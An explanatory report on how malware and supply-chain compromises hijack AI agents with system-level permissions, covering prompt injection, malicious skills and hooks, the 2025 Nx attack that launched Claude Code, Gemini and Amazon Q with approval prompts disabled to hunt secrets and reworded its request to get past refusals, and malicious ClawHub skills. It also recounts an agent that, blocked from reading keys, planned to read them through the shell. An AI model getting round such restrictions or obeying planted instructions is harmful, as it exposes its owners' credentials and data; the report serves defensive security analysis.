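# Malware and Supply-Chain Compromise as Routes to Hijacking AI Agents with System-Level Permissions

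## What an AI agent can reach on a personal computer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and send messages. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one exchange to the next and pursues a goal through a sequence of actions. Many agents now run on people's own computers with system-level permissions, which let them do most of what the logged-in user can do.

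Hijacking an agent means making it use those permissions for someone other than its owner. The attacker may begin with malware, which is software written to harm or rob the person whose computer runs it, or with a supply-chain compromise, which reaches its victims through software or updates they already trust. Either way, the damage depends largely on what the agent could reach before the attack.

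### The agent loop

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents mainly for programming. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that its owner instructs through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. All three work in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version step by step. The program around the model, called the "harness", assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool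 call.

A user can ask Claude Code to fix failing tests without naming any files. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again, choosing each step based on the last result. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same basic loop, which starts with a chat message and ends with a saved session.

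Tool results enter the model's prompt as text, alongside the owner's request. An attacker can therefore place text in a web page, an error message or a stranger's email that the model may mistake for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that language models follow instructions in the text they receive but cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. Codex ranks the items in its prompt by role, with system messages above the user's, but it relies on the model to apply the ranking. The harness also resends the conversation so far to the model at every step, so a hostile sentence that the agent read early on can still affect what it does much later.

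Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its rules.

### Skills, MCP servers, hooks and plugins

Owners extend their agents with add-ons, and it matters for security whether an add-on depends on the model following its instructions or runs regardless of the model's output.

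A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code shows the model a short description of each skill when a session starts and loads the full text when the skill seems relevant or the user calls for it. An attacker can put malicious content in the instructions or the scripts. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, classifies an attack that needs the model to follow hostile wording separately from one that only needs code to run, even when both arrive in the same file.

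An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. For example, a server might let the agent search a company's Slack messages or query a database. Some servers run remotely, while a local one is an ordinary process that the agent starts on the owner's computer. Bolin noted in January 2026 that Codex's sandbox, an enforced boundary on what a program can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

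A hook is a command that an agent or editor runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call. If several add-ons register hooks for the same moment, Claude Code runs them all, according to Anthropic's overview of extensions. OpenClaw's plugin hooks can intercept a tool's inputs and outputs. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests does not stop a hostile shell command in a hook, because the command runs without the model's involvement.

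A plugin is an add-on that gives an agent or a code editor new functions. In Claude Code, one plugin can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers, so a user who installs it for its instructions may also get programs that start automatically. For this reason, Anthropic tells users to read a plugin's details before installing it. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* reports that Anthropic's documentation also warns that plugins can run any code with the user's privileges and that Anthropic does not control what other people put in them.

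Add-ons can also arrive without a separate installation. Claude Code reads settings, hooks and skills from a folder inside the project it is working on, and anyone who downloads a copy of the project gets that folder too. The program asks the user to trust a new project and holds back some of what the project supplies until the user agrees.

### One developer's laptop

A developer might use Claude Code for work and OpenClaw for mail and appointments, running both under her everyday user account. She would connect OpenClaw to her browser and chat accounts because it would be of little use without them.

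| What the agents can reach | What a hijacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Her files | Copy, alter or delete source code, contracts, tax records, photographs |
| The shell, where she types commands | Install further programs, change settings, send data out |
| Stored credentials: passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service who is asking | Log in to her cloud, code-hosting and publishing accounts from another computer |
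| Browser sessions | Read her mail, buy things, reset passwords on other sites |
| Messaging accounts | Write to colleagues and family in her name |
| Memory that lasts between sessions | Plant an instruction that the agent reads again next week |
| Scheduled tasks | Repeat an action while she is asleep, and after a restart |

The shell is the broadest of these permissions. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Claude Code starts with access to one project's files and needs permission for files elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* describes the agent's workspace folder as "not a hard sandbox" because the agent can open other locations on the machine unless the owner turns sandboxing on.

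Restricting one tool may also do little to protect a file if the agent can still read it through the shell. Google's programming agent Antigravity had a rule against opening certain files, including one containing cloud keys. In a November 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor, the model was blocked by that rule, noted that the rule did not cover the command line, and planned to read the keys that way, as Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

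Credentials are a greater concern than most files because a stolen key keeps working after the owner has cleaned the computer, until she revokes it or it expires. A developer's laptop holds many of them. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) warned that keys for MCP servers were often stored unencrypted in predictable places, where malware running under the user's account could find them by checking a short list of folders. Automatic backups might also copy them to the cloud.

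OpenClaw's maintainers advise owners to assume that anything in its data folder may be secret. The inventory in OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* includes WhatsApp logins, access tokens for MCP servers, credentials for the accounts that pay for the model, and saved conversations, since people paste passwords into them. An owner can replace keys in the settings with references to a separate store, but this helps only if no readable copy remains. According to OpenClaw's guidance on these references, the agent can open a leftover copy with its file or shell tools.

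An agent that controls a browser may not need a password. After a login, a website gives the browser a token that stands in for the password and usually for the second factor too, and whoever controls the browser can make use of it. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that a model attached to the owner's existing Chrome session can act as the owner wherever that session reaches. By default, OpenClaw uses a separate browser profile. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* similarly recommends a profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Following this advice makes the agent less useful, since the errands people most want to hand over tend to involve accounts they are already logged in to.

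An agent with access to a messaging account can send messages that recipients see under the name of someone they know. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with OpenClaw's message tool can by default send messages across conversations and chat services, so an instruction that arrives in one chat could produce a message in another. The agent also reads incoming messages, which makes anyone who can write to it a possible source of prompt injection. OpenClaw reduces this exposure by replying to most unknown senders with a pairing code and not processing their messages.

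Memory and scheduled tasks can make an attack persist. Claude Code writes notes for itself about the owner's preferences and loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each session. OpenClaw likewise loads workspace files into the agent's context, up to a default total of 60,000 characters. If one of those files contains a hostile sentence, the agent reads it again each time, even after the web page or program that put it there is gone. Chu cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers planted entries in agents' memories just by sending queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. Among the 116 papers in the survey, Chu found no benchmark that tests for attacks lasting across sessions, so it is hard to say how well any current agent resists them. One author sorted all the papers, but this is less likely to affect a finding of zero than a close count.

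OpenClaw has a built-in timer that wakes the agent at set times and can send the output to a chat. The timer saves its jobs to disk so that they survive a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*. The feature is meant for reminders and morning summaries, but a hijacker who could add a job could make the agent resume work when nobody is at the computer.

### Three ideas for thinking about the damage

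Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the classic rule of least privilege, that every program and every user should hold only the privileges the job requires. The rule limits the damage an accident or an attack can do, but it does not prevent the attack. For example, a calculator without network access cannot leak anything over the network, even if someone has tampered with it.

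General-purpose agents fit this rule poorly because nobody knows in advance what the job will require. Fixing a failing test may take one edit, or it may require a new package, a database password and a look at a website. Granting permissions for every task the agent might do gives it access to nearly everything, but granting them one at a time means the owner has to answer a stream of requests. Truong-Le and colleagues classify least privilege as a control that contains an attack after it has succeeded. They also found 660 explicit pairings of a safeguard with an attack in the literature, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them. Least privilege is long established and well supported in ordinary software, but there is less evidence of its value for agents.

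Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) explains how a program can do harm without anyone having broken into it. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The operators had given it the right to write in a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to track which one justified which action. Hardy's remedy was to have the person making a request supply the permission along with the file name, so that a program could not use its own rights to carry out someone else's request.

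An agent that reads a prompt injection is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler, but it is less able to tell who is making a request. The compiler received the file name as an argument from a particular user, whereas an agent's model receives the request and the rest of the text in one prompt and has to infer from the wording who is asking. The agent has the owner's rights on the laptop, even though the attacker may have none.

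Willison's "lethal trifecta" is narrower and easier to apply. An agent is open to data theft by prompt injection if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant text that gets the agent to fetch the data and send it out. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. In June 2025, Willison listed 17 products in which he had seen such attacks reported since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But a vendor cannot do this for a user who combines tools from several sources, as the developer in the example has. Her laptop has all three elements from the first day: her files, the web pages and packages her agents read, and a shell that can open network connections.

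Willison prefers to block the agent from sending data out because this fix reduces the agent's usefulness the least, but it must be done carefully. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a list of approved addresses, which included Anthropic's own service. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that a hijacked agent could upload the victim's files to the attacker's account on that service.

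Developers have also tried to make the models and the checks around them harder to fool. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions, a large change from 2025. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He raised the case of a third-party package whose instructions say to run a helper program before the tests, where the helper is malicious. An honest package might require the same step, and he could not see how a reviewer would tell the difference.

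As a checklist, the trifecta covers only theft, so an agent that passes could still delete files or send a damaging message. It also covers only attacks that work through text. A malicious hook is a program, so it can read and send data without deceiving a model.

### Why the operating system offers little protection

Operating systems for personal computers grew out of systems built for machines that many people shared, and the main boundary they enforce is still between user accounts. Every file has an owner, and every program runs as the user who started it. When a program tries to open a file, the system checks whether that user is allowed to open it. On a shared computer, this stops one person from reading another's mail.

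The developer's agents run under her user account, so they pass the same permission checks she does, as does any malware she starts by accident. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend setting the permissions on its data folder so that only the owner's account can read it. This protects the folder from other people who use the machine, but not from other programs she runs. The maintainers state in their documentation that any process with access to the files can read the saved conversations, and they advise running agents under separate user accounts or on separate machines for stronger isolation. With a separate account, the operating system's existing access controls apply between the agent and its owner, which gives some protection, but the agent also loses access to the files and logins that made it convenient.

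An agent running under an ordinary account usually needs an administrator's approval to install software for all users or replace parts of the system. But the developer's code, keys, mail and photographs belong to her own account, so a thief can take them without administrator rights. Newer systems also restrict some of what individual programs can do. Phones keep each app's files separate, and macOS asks before an application opens the Documents folder or uses the camera. Command-line agents weaken the macOS check, because a program started from a terminal generally shares the access the user has given the terminal.

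### Two routes to a hijacked agent

In the first route, malware reaches a computer that already has an agent on it by ordinary means. The malware may send the agent instructions, using a program that the owner trusts and has already logged in to her services. Or it may change the agent's settings, add a hook or write to its memory, so that the agent works for the attacker the next time she starts it. According to OpenClaw's own description, its security model treats anyone who can modify its data folder or settings as a trusted operator. Malware running under the owner's account can modify both.

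In the second route, the owner installs the malicious component herself, as a skill from a public marketplace, a plugin, a code package or an update to a program she has used for months. Truong-Le and colleagues list skills, plugins, MCP servers, configuration files and software dependencies among the carriers, and they stress that an attacker can insert malicious content long before it takes effect. A skill may sit unused until a task requires it, and a harmless plugin may become malicious in a later version. The owner's approval covers only what was there when she installed it. An attack can also combine the two routes, with a tampered package delivering malware that then searches for an agent.

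## Nx, August 2025: malware that gave orders to installed agents

Nx is an open-source tool for building and testing large software projects. It has about six million downloads a week from npm, a public registry of reusable code packages. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published versions of Nx that contained an infostealer, malware that steals passwords, keys and session data. This one also checked the computer for AI agents and prompted any it found to look for sensitive files. The security company StepSecurity called the attack the first known case of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply-chain attack.

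The attacker left the stolen data public, so security companies could use it to count how often the agents complied. Their counts are among the few measurements of agent hijacking from a real attack.

### How the attacker got the right to publish

Nx's developers keep its source code in a repository on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes. On August 21 they added an automated job that checked the title of each proposal. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, explains that the job passed the title to a shell without cleaning it first, so an outsider could run commands by putting them in a title. The job also ran with the project's permissions, and an old GitHub default let it change the repository. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but had not changed existing ones.

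Security researcher Adnan Khan publicly warned of the flaw about six hours after it appeared, according to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*. Nx's developers tried to withdraw the job the next day, but outsiders could still reach it. On August 24, the attacker used it to run a script inside Nx's release process, and the script copied the token that authorized publishing to npm.

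Two days later the attacker used this token to publish the malicious versions. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* notes that the attacker uploaded them directly to npm without changing the source code on GitHub. A developer who read that code before updating would not have found the malware.

The malicious versions lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record of where a package was built and from what source. Nx's developers knew from this that the packages had not come from their own release process. But npm lets people install packages without one, and the malicious versions stayed available for about four hours.

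### What the malware did on a victim's computer

Installing or updating Nx was enough to run the malware, because npm ran the package's installation script automatically. Some victims did not choose to update. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated a case in which an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, and the extension triggered the update that ran the malware, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026).

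The malware used ordinary code for most of the theft. This code collected GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, settings where developers often keep keys. It then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in their account and put the stolen data there. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a study of the leaked data by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attacker chose this method because it required no server that might expose them.

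The malware also looked for three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with the approval prompts turned off and asked it to search the computer and list files that might contain secrets. The malware's own code then uploaded the files on the list.

The malware entered its request where the user's request would normally go, so the request appeared to come from the user and the agent could judge it only by its content. The attacker did not need prompt injection, and training a model to ignore instructions in web pages and emails would not have helped.

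The attacker rewrote the request during the attack. Wiz found three versions of the malicious code across more than a dozen releases, which the attacker published within about two hours, according to Safety's timeline. One version presented the search as an authorized security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. In an interview for Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), Paul McCarty of Safety said the attacker rewrote the request to get past the agents' safeguards, produce fuller lists and speed up the search. In McCarty's tests, agents sometimes ignored their safeguards.

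### What the attackers did with the stolen tokens

GitHub took down most of the public repositories on August 27. This did not disable the credentials in them, which anyone could have copied by then. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of August 28, and almost 80% on the evening of August 29. After GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, the share fell to about 5%. Wiz contacted more than 50 large affected organizations, and the vast majority said this was the first they had heard of the incident.

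In the meantime, attackers used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organizations. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches code for leaked credentials, counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, including 11,168 that still worked. On August 31, another wave exposed more than 500 repositories from a single organization.

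In the Mandiant case, the malware stole an employee's GitHub token, and two days later a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used it to search the company's automated build system for more credentials. The group found a service account that the company's Amazon cloud trusted. This account could create new roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights, less than 72 hours after the token theft. The group copied stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. Google Cloud's investigators blamed the service account's excessive permissions, and wrote that without the standing right to create administrators, the attack would have been much slower or would have failed.

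The agent on the employee's computer contributed little to the attack. Google Cloud reports only that the malware used it to "attempt" a search. The rest of the attack depended on the GitHub token, which ordinary code had stolen.

### How often the agents complied

The first wave exposed secrets from more than 1,700 users, and Wiz obtained the leaked data for over 1,000 of them. The part of the attack that used agents had to succeed at several stages, and it failed for some users at each one.

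The malware could only use an agent that was installed and working. About half of the victims had at least one of Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q installed. Claude Code was the most common, while roughly 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Some of these agents could not run because the account was out of credit or had a login problem. In other cases, Claude Code required the owner's approval before it would run without approval prompts.

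The model then had to accept the task. Claude refused in almost a quarter of interactions. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, while Gemini refused less often. These refusals are unpredictable, because a model may accept a request on one run and refuse it on the next.

For the attack to work, an agent that accepted the malware's instructions also had to search in the right place. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could open stopped almost a quarter of its interactions. In many other cases, across all three agents, the search covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

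Wiz concluded that the agents' part of the attack succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The company found more than 20,000 leaked files from 225 users, containing fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, most of them keys for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the first version of the request to the agents covered wallet files.

GitGuardian published its own figures earlier, on August 28, and they differ.

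| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Data examined | Leaks from over 1,000 users | 1,079 leaks containing at least one secret, all from August 27 |
| Victims with an agent installed | About 50% | 33% |
| What counted as success | The agent's search led to stolen data | The agent wrote the list of files |
| Success rate | Under a quarter of cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems (26%) |

The estimates of the share of victims with an agent, 33% and 50%, may differ partly because GitGuardian and Wiz counted different things. GitGuardian counted systems, apparently one for each leaked repository, whereas Wiz counted victims, some of whom had run the malware several times and had several repositories. GitGuardian also looked only at leaks from a period of about 15 hours. Neither difference clearly explains a gap this large.

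The success rates are almost the same, but they may be shares of different groups. GitGuardian's 26% is a share of the systems that had an agent, or about 9% of all the systems it examined. Wiz does not say what its "cases" are a share of. The 225 users whose files leaked are a little under a quarter of its sample, which suggests that its rate is a share of all victims. In that case, nearly half of the victims with an agent lost files through it. But if Wiz did not count searches that returned only Nx's own files, the true rate among agent owners would be lower and closer to GitGuardian's.

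The companies also differ on why the agents failed. GitGuardian suggested that many had refused, and called this an unintentional but valuable security control. Wiz attributed a smaller share of the failures to refusals, and also found broken configurations, folder limits and searches in the wrong place. Wiz had more data and separated the causes, so its explanation is probably better. It is also less reassuring, because an attacker could fix some of the problems Wiz found with a better-written request.

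### What an agent adds to malware

A skeptic can argue that malware running under the victim's account gains nothing by going through the agent and only adds ways to fail, because it already has the agent's access to files. The Nx figures support this argument for file theft. Wiz reports more than 2,000 unique, verified secrets in the first wave of leaks. Fewer than 100 came from the agents' searches, so ordinary code accounted for roughly 95% or more. The task also required little intelligence, since the first version of the request listed folders and file-name patterns. A conventional search program would not have refused the task and could have searched for the same files.

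Other researchers have been skeptical of AI malware in general. xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats*, based on a talk Candid Wüest gave in late 2025, concludes that attackers do not yet gain significant benefits from malware that relies fully on AI, because it is unreliable and existing tools can still detect what it does. Ruben Boonen of IBM had seen no demonstration of AI enabling something that was impossible without it. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) was harsher about a group that included the Nx malware, which Google calls QUIETVAULT. The headline is wrong about QUIETVAULT as a whole, because only the part that used agents did badly. The malware exposed thousands of credentials, and Google Threat Intelligence Group lists it as used in real operations.

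One argument for using an agent is that it makes malware more flexible. A search based on a fixed list of file names finds only what its author thought of, while an agent can look around an unfamiliar computer and recognize a key in an oddly named file. Wiz accepts this advantage but says the malware also becomes less consistent, because it depends on more things going right. The Nx data offer little evidence for the advantage. The agents found some valid keys, but nobody ran a conventional search on the same computers, so it is hard to say how many of those keys such a search would have missed.

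In remarks quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Socket argued that conventional tools have more trouble spotting malicious intent written in plain language than a suspicious network address in the code. Wüest is less worried, because a request stored inside malware is fixed text that defenders can learn to recognize. But the Nx malware used the victim's own agent, so it avoided the weaknesses of Wüest's other examples of AI malware. One program relied on 283 access keys built into its code, all since revoked, and another needed a 13-gigabyte model. Wüest cites the Nx case as a sign that the balance may change.

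Socket also argued that any tool able to start an agent "inherits" its access. This adds little for files, which the malware could already access. It could matter more when an agent is connected to other services, such as a company database behind a remote MCP server, because malware could ask the agent for the data without finding a key or knowing how the service works. The Nx malware never tried this. It had the agents search for files, where they had the least to add, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well attacks on connected accounts would work.

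The figures also describe the agents of August 2025. Better agents may search more effectively but also refuse more reliably, and investigators can use an agent's logs to see what the malware requested. Google Cloud advises companies to monitor agents as closely as administrative command-line tools. By September 2026, attackers were also stealing and selling credentials for AI tools and planting files in agents' project folders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

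### What Nx changed

According to Strumpflohner, one critical mistake was that anyone who gained access to the Nx repository could publish to npm. Nx has since replaced its npm token with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts packages from a release process the project has registered in advance. The release process authenticates with a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent token to steal.

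Trusted publishing alone might not have stopped the August attacker, who ran a script inside the release process. Nx therefore also requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. Automated jobs now need approval before they run on any outside contributor's proposal. Nx and its editor extension check provenance when they run the latest version of Nx.

In May 2026, an attack on TanStack, another open-source project, showed why the extra approval matters. Hsu reports in *Postmortem*, Nx's account of what followed, that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's own trusted-publishing connection. The packages carried valid provenance attestations, so they would have passed a check of those records.

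An Nx contributor installed one of these packages 77 minutes after it appeared. The project they were working on was set to reject versions less than seven days old, but its package manager was too old to support that setting and ignored it without warning. The malware stole the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds. Hsu notes that any program running as the user could have obtained the token, which supports the skeptic's view that an attacker on a developer's computer can succeed without an agent.

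A week later, the attacker used the contributor's access to publish a malicious version of the Nx Console extension. Nx had started requiring a second person to approve releases of its main packages but had overlooked the extension, which any core contributor could still release alone. A maintainer noticed a routine notification email and withdrew the version from Microsoft's marketplace 11 minutes later. It stayed on a second marketplace, Open VSX, for about 36 minutes.

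Microsoft counted 28 installations, while Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations, and the two companies were still investigating the discrepancy when Hsu wrote. Although the exposure was short, Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* links the extension to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. Nx now requires a second person to approve every release of the extension, and it monitors its GitHub logs for the kind of suspicious activity that went unnoticed for a week.

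## ClawHub, 2026: malicious skills in a public marketplace

Attackers could publish on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, just by opening an account, whereas the attacker behind the Nx malware first had to steal a token. In late January and early February 2026, a handful of accounts uploaded hundreds of malicious skills, most of which told users to install malware presented as a required component. OpenClaw's maintainers have since added several stages of screening, which work best against known malware and are much weaker against skills that do harm through ordinary written instructions.

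### A marketplace without review

According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, an early version of the marketplace's documentation, a publisher uploaded a skill as a folder of files, and ClawHub stored it, gave it a version number and listed it in search results. Nobody reviewed the skill before it was listed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the only restriction was that a publisher needed a GitHub account at least one week old.

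The maintainers hoped this rule would slow abuse without shutting out honest contributors, but it could not stop an attacker who had taken over someone else's account. The antivirus company Bitdefender identified 14 accounts that published malicious skills, and its *Technical Advisory* suggests that several belonged to legitimate developers who had lost control of them. One account dated from 2016 and had published both clean and malicious skills.

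ClawHub was also growing quickly. According to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), the marketplace had fewer than 2,000 skills in January, and Tencent scanned nearly 50,000 in April. On January 30, Willison (2026) called OpenClaw the hottest project in AI and noted that its users were sharing thousands of skills, which could steal their cryptocurrency.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports no evidence that any security tool was checking the skills on ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes, and many of the malicious skills had the harmful instruction in their opening paragraph. ClawHub used downloads and stars to rank skills, so downloads could make a malicious skill easier to find. One attacker's skills had almost 7,000 downloads in total, and some were among the most downloaded on the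 site.

### ClawHavoc

The first malicious skill appeared on January 27, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company. Mass uploads began on January 31. The next day, the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with help from his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself.

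A typical ClawHavoc skill came with hundreds of lines of professional-looking documentation for a plausible task, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarizing YouTube videos. A section headed "Prerequisites" said the skill would not work until the user installed another program. Windows users had to download and open a file, and Mac users had to copy a command into the terminal.

The program was malware, and Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, documents, keys for logging in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could record what the user typed.

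Roughly half of the campaign's skills offered help with cryptocurrency or the prediction market Polymarket. Others posed as YouTube tools or software updaters, and 29 used ClawHub's name or a misspelling of it. Antiy CERT argues that technically skilled people were especially exposed because they are used to installing extra components for AI tools and can follow instructions that involve opening a terminal, which less experienced users might not have managed.

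Most of these attacks did not depend on the agent's permissions, because a person ran the command and the malware then worked as it would on any computer. Still, the agent could make the request more convincing. Bitdefender describes skills that had the agent show the user a false error message and a command to fix it, so the advice seemed to come from the assistant. Other skills from the same period addressed the agent directly, and an agent with shell access could run the command itself.

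Three of the six skills outside the main campaign depended more on the agent. Two provided a working search of Polymarket but also gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search. The third posed as a weather tool and copied the OpenClaw settings file that holds keys for paid AI services. Refusing to install extra components would not have protected an owner from these three skills.

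It is unclear how many people ClawHavoc harmed. On February 5, Antiy CERT found 60 malicious skills still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. But a download does not show that the user followed the skill's instructions.

### Why the counts differ

Several companies counted malicious skills in February, and their counts range from 341 to 1,184. The often-quoted figure of about 17% comes from Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, which does not give its sample size.

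| Who counted | When | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | February 1 | 341 | 12% of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | Up to February 3 | 386 | Not given |
| Bitdefender, consumer report | First week of February | Not given | Around 17% of the skills analyzed |
| Bitdefender, business report | Early February | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% of packages |
| Antiy CERT | Up to February 5 | 1,184 | Not given; the count includes removed skills |
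| Koi, update | February 16 | 824 | Under 8% of more than 10,700 skills |

Timing explains part of the difference between the counts. Bitdefender saw one account publish a new malicious skill every few minutes, so a count could be out of date within hours. Bitdefender linked 199 skills to this account in one report, while Antiy CERT linked 390.

Antiy CERT's total of 1,184 is also higher than Koi's figure from 11 days later because it covers ClawHub's entire historical repository, including skills that the maintainers had already taken down. Dividing the 1,184 by the 3,498 skills that remained on ClawHub after the cleanup would be a mistake, since many of the 1,184 had been removed.

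The companies may also have used different units. For the most prolific account, OpenSourceMalware and Bitdefender both counted 354 malicious skills, but Antiy CERT counted 677 "packages". Some of the gap may come from later uploads, or from counting several versions of the same skill.

Koi and Bitdefender also used different methods of checking. Yomtov confirmed Koi's original findings by hand, whereas Bitdefender's figure of almost 900 came from initial scans with its own automated checker. Bitdefender then studied about 400 of the skills in depth. Koi, Bitdefender and Antiy CERT promoted their own protection alongside their counts, but they agree that there were hundreds of malicious skills and that a few accounts published most of them.

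Two accounts uploaded 90% of the malicious skills Antiy CERT counted. The percentages therefore mostly reflect how fast a few attackers uploaded to a small marketplace, and are a poor guide to a typical user's chance of installing malware. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell because the marketplace nearly quadrupled.

### Reports and virus scanning

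OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a button for reporting skills. ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported, but each user could have only 20 reports open at a time. Hiding 354 skills published by one account would have taken 1,416 reports from at least 71 users. Moderators could act faster by banning the account.

In early February, OpenSourceMalware complained that most of the malicious skills were still in OpenClaw's public code repository, although ClawHub had deleted some of the publishers. A GitHub security advisory announced on February 3 that the skills were gone, but two days later Antiy CERT found 60 still available.

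Later that month, OpenClaw began checking every skill with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 antivirus engines. As OpenClaw described the process, ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of each new skill and checks whether VirusTotal has already analyzed the same files. If not, ClawHub uploads them. A language model at VirusTotal then reads the instructions and any scripts and summarizes what the skill does.

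ClawHub approved skills with a benign scan result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily. The announcement called the scanning "not a silver bullet" and acknowledged that a skill could contain plain-language instructions for an agent to do something malicious without matching any virus signature.

### Why plain language is hard to judge

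Antivirus engines mainly look for files that match or resemble known malware, but a malicious skill may contain only text. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a ClawHavoc skill that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, which contained almost no code, but 16 engines flagged the program that it led Mac users to install.

A language model can read the instructions, but it must then judge whether they are malicious. Many legitimate skills also require the user to install a program or supply a key, so the model faces the same problem Willison raised about packages with a helper program.

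Whether a skill is malicious can also depend on what the agent's owner wants. A skill that summarizes email and sends the summaries to a chat channel is useful if the owner chose the channel, but it steals the owner's mail if the publisher chose it, even though the agent performs much the same actions. Scanning only the skill may not reveal what the owner agreed to.

Badly written skills further complicate the decision about what to block. VirusTotal found many that were dangerous because of careless mistakes, such as leaving keys in the code or asking for excessive permissions. In an example from OpenClaw, a skill written with good intentions directs an agent to a command that could wipe a company's live systems if the agent chose the wrong option. Blocking all such skills would protect users from these accidents but remove many useful tools.

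### ClawScan and the NVIDIA partnership

OpenClaw responded with ClawScan, an AI reviewer that weighs several kinds of evidence before giving a verdict. An early version was an OpenAI Codex agent instructed to look for risks specific to AI agents. On June 1, 2026, OpenClaw announced that it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA to expand the system.

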